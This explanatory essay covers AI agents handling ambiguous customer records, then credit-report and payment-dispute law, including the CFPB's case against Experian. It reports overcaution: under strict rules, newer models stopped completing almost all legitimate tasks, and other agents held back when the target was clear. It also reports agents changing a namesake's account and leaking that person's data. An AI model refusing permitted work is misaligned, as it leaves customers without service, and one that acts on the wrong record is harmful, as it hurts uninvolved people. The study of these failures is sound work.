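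Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but trust a claim about any other record unless that record is in view. The experiment cannot confirm this because the two sets of tasks differ in several other ways. If they are right, a caller who says "that debt isn't mine" would prompt the agent to look at the debt, but a caller who says "I have no other account with you" would make the agent less likely to look for another account.

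In all these tasks, as in KC-Bench, the database is right. An agent that refuses to delete the folder is following the record, and would also refuse if the item count were out of date.

### A shop with two customers of the same name

The researchers then used tau-bench, a standard test in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated shop. The shop's lookup takes a name and a US zip code and returns the first customer who matches. No two of the test's 500 customers shared both, so this had never caused trouble. The researchers took 87 tasks in which the customer gives a zip code and no email address, and gave each customer a namesake with the same zip code but a different street and different orders. Thirteen earlier agents did every task, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, also played the customer throughout.

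The experiment compared four lookups. The original one returns the first match, and the complete one returns every match. The masked one returns every match with part of the street address hidden. The street check returns an error if two customers match, and then returns an account only if the agent supplies a street that fits one of them.

| Percent of conversations | Changed the namesake's account | Leaked the namesake's data | Named the namesake's street | Completed the task |
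|---|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake | – | – | – | 66.0 |
| Original lookup, namesake first | 25.8 | 92.0 | 28.1 | 11.8 |
| Original lookup, namesake second | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 65.0 |
| Complete lookup | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| Masked lookup | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

In these runs, the customer knew their street and would give it if the agent asked. The figures for the complete and masked lookups are averages over both orderings of the two customers. A leak means the agent told the customer something found only in the namesake's records, such as an email address, an order number or a full street address. The table has a separate count of cases where the agent gave away the street name.

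The original lookup did no harm when the real customer came first in the database, so a company could test it for a long time without noticing the problem. When the namesake came first, agents usually assumed the account was the caller's and read out its details. In about a quarter of conversations they also changed it, for example by cancelling one of the namesake's orders. When customers followed the original script, which did not tell them to give their street, agents changed the wrong account in 23.2 percent of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol also made this mistake, in 11 and 7 of 40 conversations respectively.

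The complete lookup stopped most of these changes, but it also gave the agent two customers' profiles, and agents often told the caller something from the wrong one. Masking was meant to prevent that. However, agents needed to know which of the two partly hidden addresses was the caller's, so they read out both and let the caller choose, which disclosed part of the other customer's address. GPT-6.1 sol named the other customer's street in 31 of the 37 conversations where this was possible. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same information and did so in only one. Reading out both addresses also weakens authentication, because an impostor who doesn't know the street can pick one of the two.

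The street check avoids this because the software compares the street with both records and shows the agent neither until one matches. The agent has to ask an open question ("What is your street address?") and cannot reveal a record it hasn't seen. If customers are truthful and know their street, the zeros in the table follow from this design. The experiment was needed to show whether agents could still do their work, and they completed about as many tasks as when the customer had no namesake. The check both withholds the records and identifies the detail that would distinguish them, and the researchers did not test these two features separately. They also point out that the check will give account access to anyone who knows the street, so a company still needs authentication.

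A question is useful only if the answer can distinguish the two accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol together changed the wrong account 14 times after warning the customer that it might be the wrong one. In ten of those cases, the customer had given an answer that fitted both accounts. In the other four, the agent had called the account verified and the customer had then told it to go ahead.

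Stricter wording did not solve the problem either. The researchers kept the original lookup but added a note that other customers might match, and a policy that in that case a name and zip code prove nothing until the customer gives a detail that singles out one account. The two newest models stopped changing wrong accounts, but only because they stopped changing any accounts. Under the same rules, they completed 2 of 80 tasks for customers who had no namesake, down from 67.

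In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) found a similar trade-off in office tasks, such as emailing the right Alex. Agents that had to act chose the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26 percent of runs. The researchers then let an agent act only if its best candidate scored high enough and clearly beat the second best. This cut wrong choices to zero, but it also cut completed tasks from 74 to 32 percent, and to 26 percent in a stricter version. Most of the loss was avoidable, because only 5 of the 60 tasks were truly ambiguous. In about 60 percent of runs, the agent held back even though the available information identified the right target. The street check did better because it gave the agent a specific question that the customer could answer.

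A real agent would probably seldom face a lookup like the shop's. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several possible matches, three of them in tests for agents. Many more tools limit the number of results. Of those built for practical use, 40 percent gave no sign that they had left anything out, usually because the tool discarded a signal that the underlying service provides. Nearly all of these return at least ten records, so they would list both Sophia Silvas, but they could still leave out an eleventh person with the same name.

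### Is every question worth asking?

The look-or-ask standard applies no matter how unlikely a mix-up is. An agent with the shop's original lookup would have to question every customer, even if only one in 500 has a namesake with the same zip code. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the agent would ask a question only when its expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking it.

Some invented figures show how much the two rules differ. Suppose a customer has a namesake with probability r, and the lookup then returns the wrong account half the time. If changing the wrong account does 600 of harm, a question that always identifies the right account prevents an average of r/2 × 600, or 300r, of harm. If asking the question does 5 of harm, it is worth asking when r is above 1 in 60. With r at 1 in 500, questioning 1,000 customers would do 5,000 of harm and prevent an average of one wrong change,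 which would have done 600.

Such errors can be rare when people do the work, as they do in hospitals. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* reports 11,537 cases in 2018 in which a clinician placed an order for one patient, withdrew it and placed it again for another. That is about one in 1,900 of the 21.4 million orders, although the method misses errors that nobody noticed. At that rate, a question that prevents a loss of 600 is worth asking only if it costs less than about 0.32. But *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports that even an error rate just under one in 1,000 would mean about 600,000 orders for the wrong patient each year in the United States.

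Whether an agent should ask a person a question also depends on who else needs that person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person, or carry on with other work. A question that an agent could have answered by searching may delay one that only the person can answer. They show that no policy that considers each task separately can be optimal, because the right question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay the other, cut costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. If every agent in a benefits office escalated each possible mix-up, staff would have less time for disputes that only they can settle.

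The case for weighing consequences is therefore strong, but the calculation can go wrong here. The agent has to know r, and if the lookup hides the second record, nothing in the conversation will reveal whether this customer has a namesake. The company could count the namesakes in its database and supply the figure, but it could then also have the lookup report them. Dong and colleagues' method has the model estimate its own uncertainty, and they found those estimates less reliable in medical diagnosis than in a guessing game. In one series of tests, their method also did worse than simpler rules when questions carried the largest penalties. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while never asking scored zero.

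A deeper problem is that the formula of Dong and colleagues counts only the user's losses. It defines a good result as one that fits what the user wants, and it counts the user's time and effort against asking a question. The namesake is not part of the conversation, and the caller loses little if the agent reads out the namesake's address, so an agent that considers only the caller will ask too seldom. The institution would have to add the namesake's loss to the formula, just as it has to count the person's loss from a wrong record in the cost comparison at the start.

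The same gap weakens the argument for acting first and correcting later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and letting the user correct it. The agent asked less when corrections were easy, and it needed less clarification from the user overall. This approach is close to the third condition of the look-or-ask standard, and it makes sense for a question about the user's own wishes. But a caller who hears that an order has been cancelled may not realise that it was someone else's. To make the cancellation reversible, the shop would also have to tell the namesake.

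Better lookups remove most of the disagreement between the two rules. When the lookup counts every matching account, the agent can serve a customer who has no namesake without asking anything. When it finds two matches, the chance of picking the wrong one is about half, so a question that costs 5 prevents an average loss of 300, and under both rules the agent asks. Hospitals have found a similar check that takes none of the clinicians' time. In a study of 2.6 million orders, displaying the patient's photograph at the top of the record was associated with significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient.

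### When the street on file is the disputed entry

The street check assumes that the stored street is right. Suppose that the caller from Mill Street moved within the same postcode, and that another claimant there shares her name. She gives her new address, which matches neither record, so the lookup returns an error. The agent never reaches her file, so it cannot consider whether the old address is wrong, mark it as contested or pass the dispute on with the evidence from the file. Zhao and colleagues did not test customers who lie about the street, do not know it, or correctly give a street that differs from the stored one.

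Asking for a previous address would help this caller, who knows where she used to live, but not someone whose address a clerk had mistyped, because she couldn't guess the mistake. The researchers' check tolerates some misspellings, because it accepts the right house number followed by the first word of the street name. If the address on file were 14 Mill Street, "14 Mill Road" would pass but "41 Mill Street" would not. If an impostor had changed the address, the check would admit the impostor and shut out the real customer, much as the bank's security questions shut out Woods. It also could not distinguish between a father and son who share a name and a home, whose credit files can get mixed up too.

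The lookup therefore needs a second method that does not depend on the disputed entry, such as an order number or a code sent to a phone the customer registered earlier. If that fails too, the software could open a case for staff and attach the caller's statement and the candidate records, without showing those records to the agent, so that the agent cannot leak them. Staff could then look for evidence of where the caller lives.

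Finding her record still wouldn't settle the dispute. In the look-or-ask standard, σ is a set of database states, so an agent that reads "14 Mill Street" has learned only that the database contains this address. Applying the second condition to her address wouldn't help either, because the agent would ask where she lives and accept her answer without any check. An agent can use the standard to tell whether it has the right file open, but the office needs an independent check to decide which address belongs in it.

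## Credit-report disputes in the United States

Since the early 1970s, Americans have been able to dispute the records that credit bureaus hold about them. A bureau usually responds by asking the company that supplied the record whether it is correct, so this system shows what can go wrong when an institution escalates a dispute to the source of the entry.

Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, dominate credit reporting. Lenders and debt collectors send them details of people's accounts, and the bureaus sell reports to other lenders, landlords and employers. Nobody can opt out, and a false debt can keep someone from getting a mortgage, a flat or a job.

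### From the letter to the result

Suppose a man owed $5,000 on a credit card, and his bank agreed to settle for $3,000. He paid, but his Experian report still shows that he owes $2,000. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, explains how such disputes work in its *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), part of its lawsuit against Experian. He can dispute the debt by mail, by phone, or through Experian's website or app, and he can send the settlement letter as evidence. Experian typically processes more than a million disputes a month.

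If he sends documents, Experian's staff first decide whether they are conclusive enough to change the entry at once. Staff settle only a minority of disputes this way. For the rest, they prepare an Automated Credit Dispute Verification form (ACDV) and send it to the bank through a web platform called e-OSCAR. This one-page form gives the man's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, the account as his report shows it, and a three-digit code for the reason he disputes it. It sometimes includes a short written description, and staff can attach his documents.

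The bank reviews the form and returns it with a two-digit code that means either the entry is accurate or Experian should change or delete it. Experian then sends the man a letter with the result. The form is typically the only communication between the bureau and the bank about the dispute.

The bank that supplied a disputed entry has the account file and the authority to correct it, so it is a sensible place to send the dispute. But because the bank is checking its own entry, its confirmation may be weak evidence that the entry is correct.

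### What the law requires

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, people can dispute an entry in their credit report for free. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. The credit bureau must notify the lender within five business days and pass on all relevant information the person sent. It must also consider that information and complete a "reasonable reinvestigation" within 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends more relevant information during the first 30. Within five business days of finishing, it must send the person the result and a revised report. If the person asks how it checked the entry, it must tell them.

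The bureau must correct or delete any entry that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. This puts the burden of proof on the bureau and the lender. If the bank had lost its records of the credit card account, the man should win even without his settlement letter. Robodebt instead made people disprove their debts.

A bureau can also accept the person's account without asking the lender. If it deletes the entry within three business days, the Act excuses it from notifying the lender of the dispute and from some of the paperwork. Congress has specified what evidence is sufficient for veterans' medical debts, requiring a bureau to delete such a debt if it receives proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for it.

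If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, the person can add a statement to their file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it offers help with writing it. If a later report contains the disputed entry, the bureau must note the dispute and include the statement or a fair summary of it. But a lender that decides by credit score alone may never read the statement.

The statement also comes only after the investigation, and these rules do not require the bureau to take the entry off the report in the meantime. Someone who disputes a debt could lose the house they are trying to buy while they wait, whereas a bank customer who disputes a payment may get a refund while the bank investigates.

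A bureau may stop investigating if it reasonably decides that a dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for example because the person has not given enough information. Within five business days of deciding this, it must tell the person why and what information it needs. Until Congress rewrote the section in 1996, the Act stated that contradictory information in someone's file was not in itself a reason to call their dispute frivolous.

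### The CFPB's case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025, alleging failures at every stage of this process. Experian called the lawsuit "completely without merit" and said it investigates "every consumer dispute thoroughly", according to ProPublica (2026). No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

According to the CFPB, the codes used to send disputes to banks often leave out the reason for the dispute. Experian's website offers the man with the settled card only one suitable option, "Account paid in full", which covers both full payment and settlement. Experian converts his answer into code 106, which means that he disputes the account's status or history, and sends it to the bank. Experian's staff use a more precise code for settlements, 010, when disputes arrive by post or phone, but the website does not. The bank could look up the account, see $2,000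 outstanding and confirm the entry without learning that he claims to have settled.

The CFPB alleges that staff also choose the wrong codes. When someone says they have paid a debt, staff send the code for "Claims account closed", sometimes even when the report already shows the account as closed. They also use a code meaning that the person gave no specific reason when the person gave one.

A vague code can also reduce what the lender has to do. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2026 that the lender's duty depends on what it learned from the description it received. *Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication* (Sarvadi, 2026) explains that a limited investigation may be enough if that description was vague. So even if a person gave a precise reason, the lender might still need to make only a brief check because the bureau left that reason out.

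Supporting documents could help when a three-digit code summarizes a dispute poorly. Experian's policy tells staff to attach any documents that add relevant information, but the CFPB alleges that staff sometimes fail to do so. A missing document might be a letter in which the lender's own debt collector acknowledges full payment. An AI agent could easily write a better summary than a three-digit code, but it would still have to send the documents, because a lender can check a letter more easily than a summary of one.

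The CFPB also alleges that Experian accepts impossible answers from lenders, such as that the overdue part of a debt is larger than the whole debt, or that someone first missed a payment a month after paying off the loan. Simple software could catch both errors by comparing two fields. Instead of asking the lender which figure is wrong, Experian allegedly sometimes alters the figures by preset rules so that they look consistent, which hides the evidence of a mistake without correcting it.

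Experian could often have checked disputes independently with little effort, according to the CFPB. Bankruptcy court records would show whether a court had cancelled a debt, and Experian's own files sometimes contained the settlement payment that a person described. Experian could also have asked the lender a specific question, such as whether it had signed the settlement agreement. The CFPB says that Experian routinely did none of this. In one group of cases, Experian allegedly rejected corrections that the lenders themselves had requested. Its software blocked the removal of joint users from accounts, and the staff who reviewed the blocked requests left more than 1,700 of these errors in place.

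People who dispute an entry may not learn what Experian decided. Some of its letters give the outcome as "Processed" and explain that the entry "was either updated or deleted". Others give it as "Updated" above identical before-and-after pictures of the account. Someone who receives such a letter can't tell whether they need to dispute the entry again.

### Debts that come back

Even a successful correction may not last. Suppose the bank accepts that it reported the $2,000 by mistake, and Experian deletes the account. If the bank later sells the account to a debt buyer, the new owner may report it again under its own name. The Act allows this, called reinsertion, only if the company supplying the entry certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the person within five business days of reinserting it. Bureaus must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted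 entries from reappearing.

The CFPB alleges that Experian's procedures stop a deleted account from being reported again only by the same company. To recognise the debt under a new owner's name, Experian could compare the original lender, the balance and the date of the first missed payment. It would need to keep a record of what it deleted and why. An AI agent that corrects a database has the same problem if another system still holds the old value and later sends it again.

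According to the CFPB, Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries between February 2019 and February 2020 instead of completing its investigations within 30 days, then processed the disputes later and put some of the entries back. Deleting a disputed entry could be a good interim measure, but only if the person knows that it may return.

### Where the case stands

Experian argued that the lawsuit came too late and was an "attempt to legislate through enforcement", Law360 reported. In March 2025, the judge refused the CFPB's request to pause the case so that its new acting director could review it. In May, the judge dismissed some claims as too old but found that the CFPB had sufficiently alleged that Experian failed to send lenders complete dispute records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025).

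The CFPB amended its complaint twice to deal with the time limits, and in October 2025 the judge ordered Experian to answer the second version. In January 2026 she struck out one of Experian's defences, which was based on the CFPB's delay, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). The two sides are now exchanging evidence, according to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

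### How many reports are wrong

The Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce the Act, published the best-known study of credit-report errors in 2013. About 1,000 people reviewed their reports with a trained helper and disputed what they thought was wrong. The commission counted an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report. One person in five had a confirmed error, and one in 20 had an error serious enough to get them refused credit or charged more for it, according to *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* by the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that works for low-income consumers. This method would miss any error that a bureau wrongly refused to correct.

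A more recent survey found errors more often, but its method was weaker. In February 2024, more than 4,000 volunteers signed up to check their credit reports and fill in a short questionnaire. Of those who managed to open a report, 44 percent said they found at least one error, according to Consumer Reports' *Almost Half of Participants in Credit Checkup Study Find Errors* (2024). Some of the errors were misspelled names or old addresses, but 27 percent of participants found more serious ones involving debts. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and people who suspect an error are probably more likely to volunteer.

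Money Talks News' *Credit Report Errors Are More Common Than You Might Think* reports that 3,200 of 4,300 volunteers were able to open their credit reports, so about a quarter were not. Some of those who, failed could not get past the security questions. If those questions are based on the person's credit file, an error in the file could prevent the person from seeing the error. In the Woods case, a bank similarly based its questions on the impostor's answers.

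Neither study measures how often disputed records are wrong, which is what a bureau needs to know. In the commission's study, about four in five people who filed a dispute got some change to a report. But they had help finding real errors and no particular reason to dispute true debts, so the share is probably lower among the disputes that bureaus receive today.

### Mixed files

Some credit reports are mixed files, which contain accounts that belong to someone else, usually a person with a similar name and Social Security number. According to NCLC, the bureaus accept a match on seven of the number's nine digits. For any nine-digit number, 2,997 others match it in seven or eight places, so telling people apart under this rule depends heavily on the name and other details.

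Loose matching lets a bureau add an account to the right person's file even if a bank clerk mistypes one digit of a Social Security number. NCLC wants the bureaus to require all nine digits to match, which would prevent many mixed files but would also leave some people's real accounts off their reports. Missing accounts can also do harm. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had deleted his mortgage history by mistake. He had paid the mortgage for ten years, but after the deletion lenders told him he did not have enough years of credit.

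When an account only partly matches a file, a bureau could check whether both belong to the same person before adding the account. It might ask the lender for the borrower's date of birth and previous address, and compare them with the file. Similarly, the shop in Zhao and colleagues' experiment required a street address to tell two customers apart.

Once accounts are in the wrong person's file, the usual dispute process may not remove them. The lender may confirm the entry because the debt exists and the balance is right, without checking whether the debt belongs to the person disputing it.

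### What happened when oversight weakened

People who cannot resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards the complaint to the company and publishes how the company closed it. ProPublica analysed these figures in March 2026 and found that Experian gave relief, such as a change to the report, in nearly 20 percent of the complaints it closed in 2024 and fewer than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax had no similar decline.

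The falls came after the Trump administration took over the CFPB in February 2025 and froze most of its work. Shortly before the takeover, Equifax had signed a legally binding agreement with the CFPB. It paid $15 million and promised to stop relying on faulty information from lenders and automatically dismissing repeated disputes from the same person. The timing of the falls fits the view that the bureaus correct more errors when a regulator is watching, although the agreement didn't cover how Equifax should handle complaints sent through the CFPB.

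The rates may also have fallen because a larger share of the complaints were false. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). If the number of valid complaints had stayed the same while the total doubled, the share ending in relief would have halved. This could explain the fall in TransUnion's rate, but Experian's fell by about 95 percent, and Equifax presumably faced the same increase in complaints.

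TransUnion told ProPublica that it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to another channel for review. Experian did not explain its figures. The CFPB argued in June 2026 that companies had used different definitions of relief, so its data did not reliably show what happened to consumers. It also noted that the three bureaus together reported relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. Some of the fall at Experian may therefore be due to a change in labelling.

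These figures cover only complaints to the regulator. People dispute errors directly with the bureaus far more often, but the bureaus do not publish how often they correct errors in response.

### Disputes against true debts

The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate. In July 2025, Experian told the CFPB that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate and that it should not have to respond to each one. Credit-repair firms charge customers to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones, and Experian says that some "mislead consumers into believing they can remove accurate information". The bureaus also blame AI bots, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

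Complaints about credit reporting rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) attributes the increase to credit-repair firms, social media influencers, businesses that promise better scores by disputing accurate entries, and AI tools that may act as a person's agent.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a reason to dispute debts they owe. If a lender doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days, the credit bureau has to delete the entry, even if the debt is real. Someone who files enough disputes may eventually get a real debt deleted this way, and AI tools make each dispute easier to write. A lender who then sees a report without the debt may lend to someone who cannot repay.

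False disputes also take time away from true ones. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million entries. If they had handled every entry by hand, they would have had about 30 seconds for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff, but not how many people it added.

In February 2026, the CFPB began to warn people that companies might ignore their complaints if they had not already gone to the credit bureau directly. In June it announced that users who create an account must confirm an email address and a mobile phone number, and that third parties must disclose their involvement. The CFPB also gave companies a new manual on how to classify their responses, and it is considering a category for users who appear to abuse the system. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, NCLC objects that the February notices make people agree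 to "onerous and legally dubious statements" before they can get help.

In August 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaints in people's own words, calling them unrepresentative and one-sided. According to ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026), those accounts had helped reporters and investigators spot problems. With only the remaining categories, it will be harder to notice when many people dispute the same kind of entry for the same reason.

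### Can a filter let the true disputes through?

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found a $240,000 student loan on her credit report that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score fell by about 85 points, and she could not get a mortgage for a home that would suit her disabled father. She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and once through the CFPB. All three bureaus responded to the CFPB complaint by saying they had verified that the debt was hers, but they did not address her documents. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for the loan. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute had come from her.

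She sued TransUnion, Equifax and Experian in January 2026. TransUnion settled soon after ProPublica published her story, while the other two denied her claims in court and the case against them continued, according to a second ProPublica (2026) article.

Sheppard's disputes looked like the work of a credit-repair firm because she repeatedly challenged a large negative entry and sent a packet of documents. The CFPB and a House subcommittee have both found that the bureaus' methods of detecting third-party involvement were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate concerns.

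This matters even if the filter is fairly good. Suppose, for example, that only 100 of 1,000 disputes are true, and the filter rejects 90 percent of the false ones and 30 percent of the true ones.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 disputes | Accepted by the filter | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True disputes | 70 | 30 |
| False disputes | 90 | 810 |
| Chance that the record is wrong | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The filter is useful because the accepted disputes are much more likely to be true. But if a wrong record does 600 of harm and a reliable check costs 20, as in the earlier example, checking all 840 rejected disputes would cost 16,800 and prevent 18,000 of harm. So the bureau should check them, or at least look for a cheaper check. A false debt that stops someone from buying a home does far more than 600 of harm. A bureau that counts only its own costs would close the cases to save the 16,800.

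TransUnion's postcard was about authentication, meaning who had sent the dispute. TransUnion could have settled this by sending a code to contact details it already trusted, or by asking Sheppard to confirm the dispute. Knowing who sent the dispute would not have shown whose loan it was. Similarly, a credit-repair firm's involvement does not show that a debt is real, and the CFPB allows third parties to submit complaints for people who have given permission.

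Repetition is also a poor reason to reject a dispute. According to *What is a frivolous or irrelevant dispute?*, a guide for bank customers, a lender may treat a dispute sent directly to it as frivolous if it is substantially the same as an earlier one that the lender has already dealt with properly. This makes sense if the first investigation was sound, but if the bureau only asked the lender to confirm its own entry, a person with a true complaint has little choice but to try again. A dispute that includes a new document should count as a new dispute, and software can easily detect when a document is new.

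The bureau would still need to check that the document is real, because AI tools can also forge letters. In Sheppard's case, it could have looked up the loan company's number itself and asked the account manager who had signed for the loan. It could also check a random sample of the disputes that its filter rejects. In the invented example, about seven in every 200 would be true, and the bureau could use that rate to estimate how many true disputes its filter was rejecting.

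### Disputes that courts call legal

Even a thorough investigation can't settle every dispute. For example, someone may agree that they signed a contract but argue that they owe nothing because the seller broke it. According to Sarvadi, appeals courts have increasingly held that bureaus and lenders are not liable for failing to find an error unless it is "objectively and readily verifiable". Bureaus cannot force anyone to testify or hand over documents, and the courts do not expect them to hold trials.

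Bureaus are still responsible for mistakes such as a wrong balance, a wrong date or a debt that a lender attached to the wrong Social Security number. The Eleventh Circuit also held them responsible for errors they could find by a straightforward application of law to facts, but not for disputes "without a straightforward answer". Lenders may have to look into some legal questions, because they know more about the account than a bureau does.

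It can be hard to tell whether a dispute is factual or legal. In a federal case in Illinois, a woman said that her card issuer had refunded late fees and interest, yet her credit report showed a growing debt. The credit bureaus called this a legal disagreement over fees and the terms of her card. She replied that they could have found the error by using her statements and "simple arithmetic". The judge let her case proceed, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

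NCLC objects that the doctrine reverses the burden of proof. The Act tells bureaus to delete what they cannot verify, but under the courts' test a bureau may escape liability because the error is hard to verify. In a Florida case that NCLC cites, a thief pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud, but the bureau and the lender kept the resulting debt on the victim's report, and the court excused them. NCLC wants states to require bureaus to investigate "legal" disputes too, and to return to them the burden of showing that an entry is verifiable.

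Another victim of identity theft, Robbin Ward, lost on appeal in 2026. Troutman's *From Texas to the Tenth Circuit* (2026) recounts that his daughter had secretly used his identity to rent a flat in Texas. Ward found the debt when he applied for a mortgage, and a jury awarded him $500,000 against the debt collector. The appeals court reduced the award to nothing, according to Denver7's *Your credit report may be harder to fix*.

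NCLC is right about the wording of the Act. But if bureaus had to delete every debt they could not legally prove, people could get true debts removed from their reports by raising arguments that only a court could settle, and credit-repair firms would quickly learn to do this. The courts' approach errs the other way by favouring the lender in cases where the bureau is least able to check the lender's claims.

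If a credit bureau cannot settle the legal question of whether a person owes a debt, it can still tell them that it has not decided, mark the entry as disputed and explain that a court would have to decide. The doctrine that bureaus cannot settle such questions gives it no reason to say that it has "verified" the debt.

It would also have to find out what the person means. "That loan isn't mine" could mean that Sheppard had never signed for it, which the loan papers would show. Another divorced borrower could say the same thing and mean that she had signed, but that a divorce court had ordered her ex-husband to pay. The loan papers would then confirm her signature but not settle whether she still owed the lender.

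## Disputed payments and the duty to refund during an investigation

Bank customers who deny making a payment are often treated better during the investigation than people who dispute a debt on their credit report, because American and European law can require the bank to return the money before the dispute is resolved.

The American rules are in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. The European Union's rules are in its second Payment Services Directive, which member states turn into national law. Both put the burden of proof on the bank, though neither requires banks to believe every customer.

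### What the bank's log can prove

Suppose a customer denies sending 400 dollars to a stranger, and the bank's log shows that someone entered the right password on her phone. The log may be accurate, but a thief, a relative or a program controlling the phone remotely could have entered the password, so the log does not show whether she agreed to the payment. Robodebt's yearly earnings records could likewise be correct and still lead to a false conclusion.

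According to Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*, the bank must prove that a disputed payment passed its authentication checks, that the bank recorded it accurately and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, under Article 72 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the recorded use of a card or password does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that she was dishonest or grossly negligent.

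The U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* requires the bank to show in court that the customer authorised the transfer or that she meets the conditions for bearing part of the loss. Her share is normally at most $50. It can rise to $500 if she waits more than two business days to report a lost card, and higher if she doesn't report a false payment on her statement within 60 days.

To meet this burden, a bank needs evidence besides the login record. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* suggests checking the account's earlier transactions and how far the payment was from where the customer lives and usually spends money. If the payment was made from her phone in Chicago an hour after her card was used to withdraw cash in Boston, someone else probably had either the phone or the card. In some cases the bank may rely on its own records, but it must look beyond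 the payment instruction if its other records could help settle the claim. Those records are a better check than rereading the login entry, though they are not fully independent of the bank.

### One transfer under two laws

An American customer can report an error by phone or in writing, up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* requires her to give enough information to identify her account and to say why she thinks there is an error, with the date and amount if possible. Someone who only asks whether a payment has gone through has not reported an error, so a clerk or AI agent has to notice if the caller goes on to dispute the payment.

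The bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, but only if it puts the disputed amount back into the account within those 10 business days, with any interest, and lets the customer spend it. This is called a provisional credit. The bank may hold back up to $50 of it, the share of the loss that the customer might have to bear. For debit-card purchases from merchants, payments made abroad and new accounts, the limit is 90 days instead of 45. The rule gives the bank a reason to finish quickly, because a slow investigation ties up its own money instead of the customer's.

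A European bank has much less time. According to the European Banking Authority's page *Article 73*, it must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day and restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority.

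Suppose that an American and a European customer each reported a false transfer worth 400 dollars on Monday 2 March 2026.

| Date | American bank | European bank |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 March | Must start investigating promptly | Receives the report |
| Tue 3 March | Investigates | Must refund, unless it reports a suspicion of fraud |
| Mon 16 March | Must decide, or give a provisional credit | May still be investigating |
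| Wed 18 March | Must have told her about the credit | – |
| Thu 16 April | Must decide | No fixed deadline |
| Fri 17 April | If she is right, must have corrected the error | If she is right, she keeps the refund |
| Tue 21 April | If she is wrong, must have explained why in writing | If she is wrong, may ask for the money back |

The American dates are the latest allowed. If the bank decides the customer did make the transfer, it must offer her copies of the documents it relied on. It can then take back the 400 dollars, but it must tell her the date and amount. For five business days after that notice, in this case until 28 April, it must keep paying the cheques and regular bills that the credit would have covered, without charging her for an overdraft. It can instead wait five business days before taking the money.

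A customer who reports the same error again has no right to a second investigation, so a careless first one can be hard to undo. She can still sue, and under the U.S. Code's *§ 1693f. Error resolution*, a court can triple her damages if the bank gave no provisional credit in time and either did not investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for believing its records were correct.

In Europe, a bank has to refund a stolen payment before it can argue that the customer was to blame. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, she entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. In October 2026 the court ruled that the bank had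 to refund her first. It could then try to recover the money from her, but it would have to prove gross negligence.

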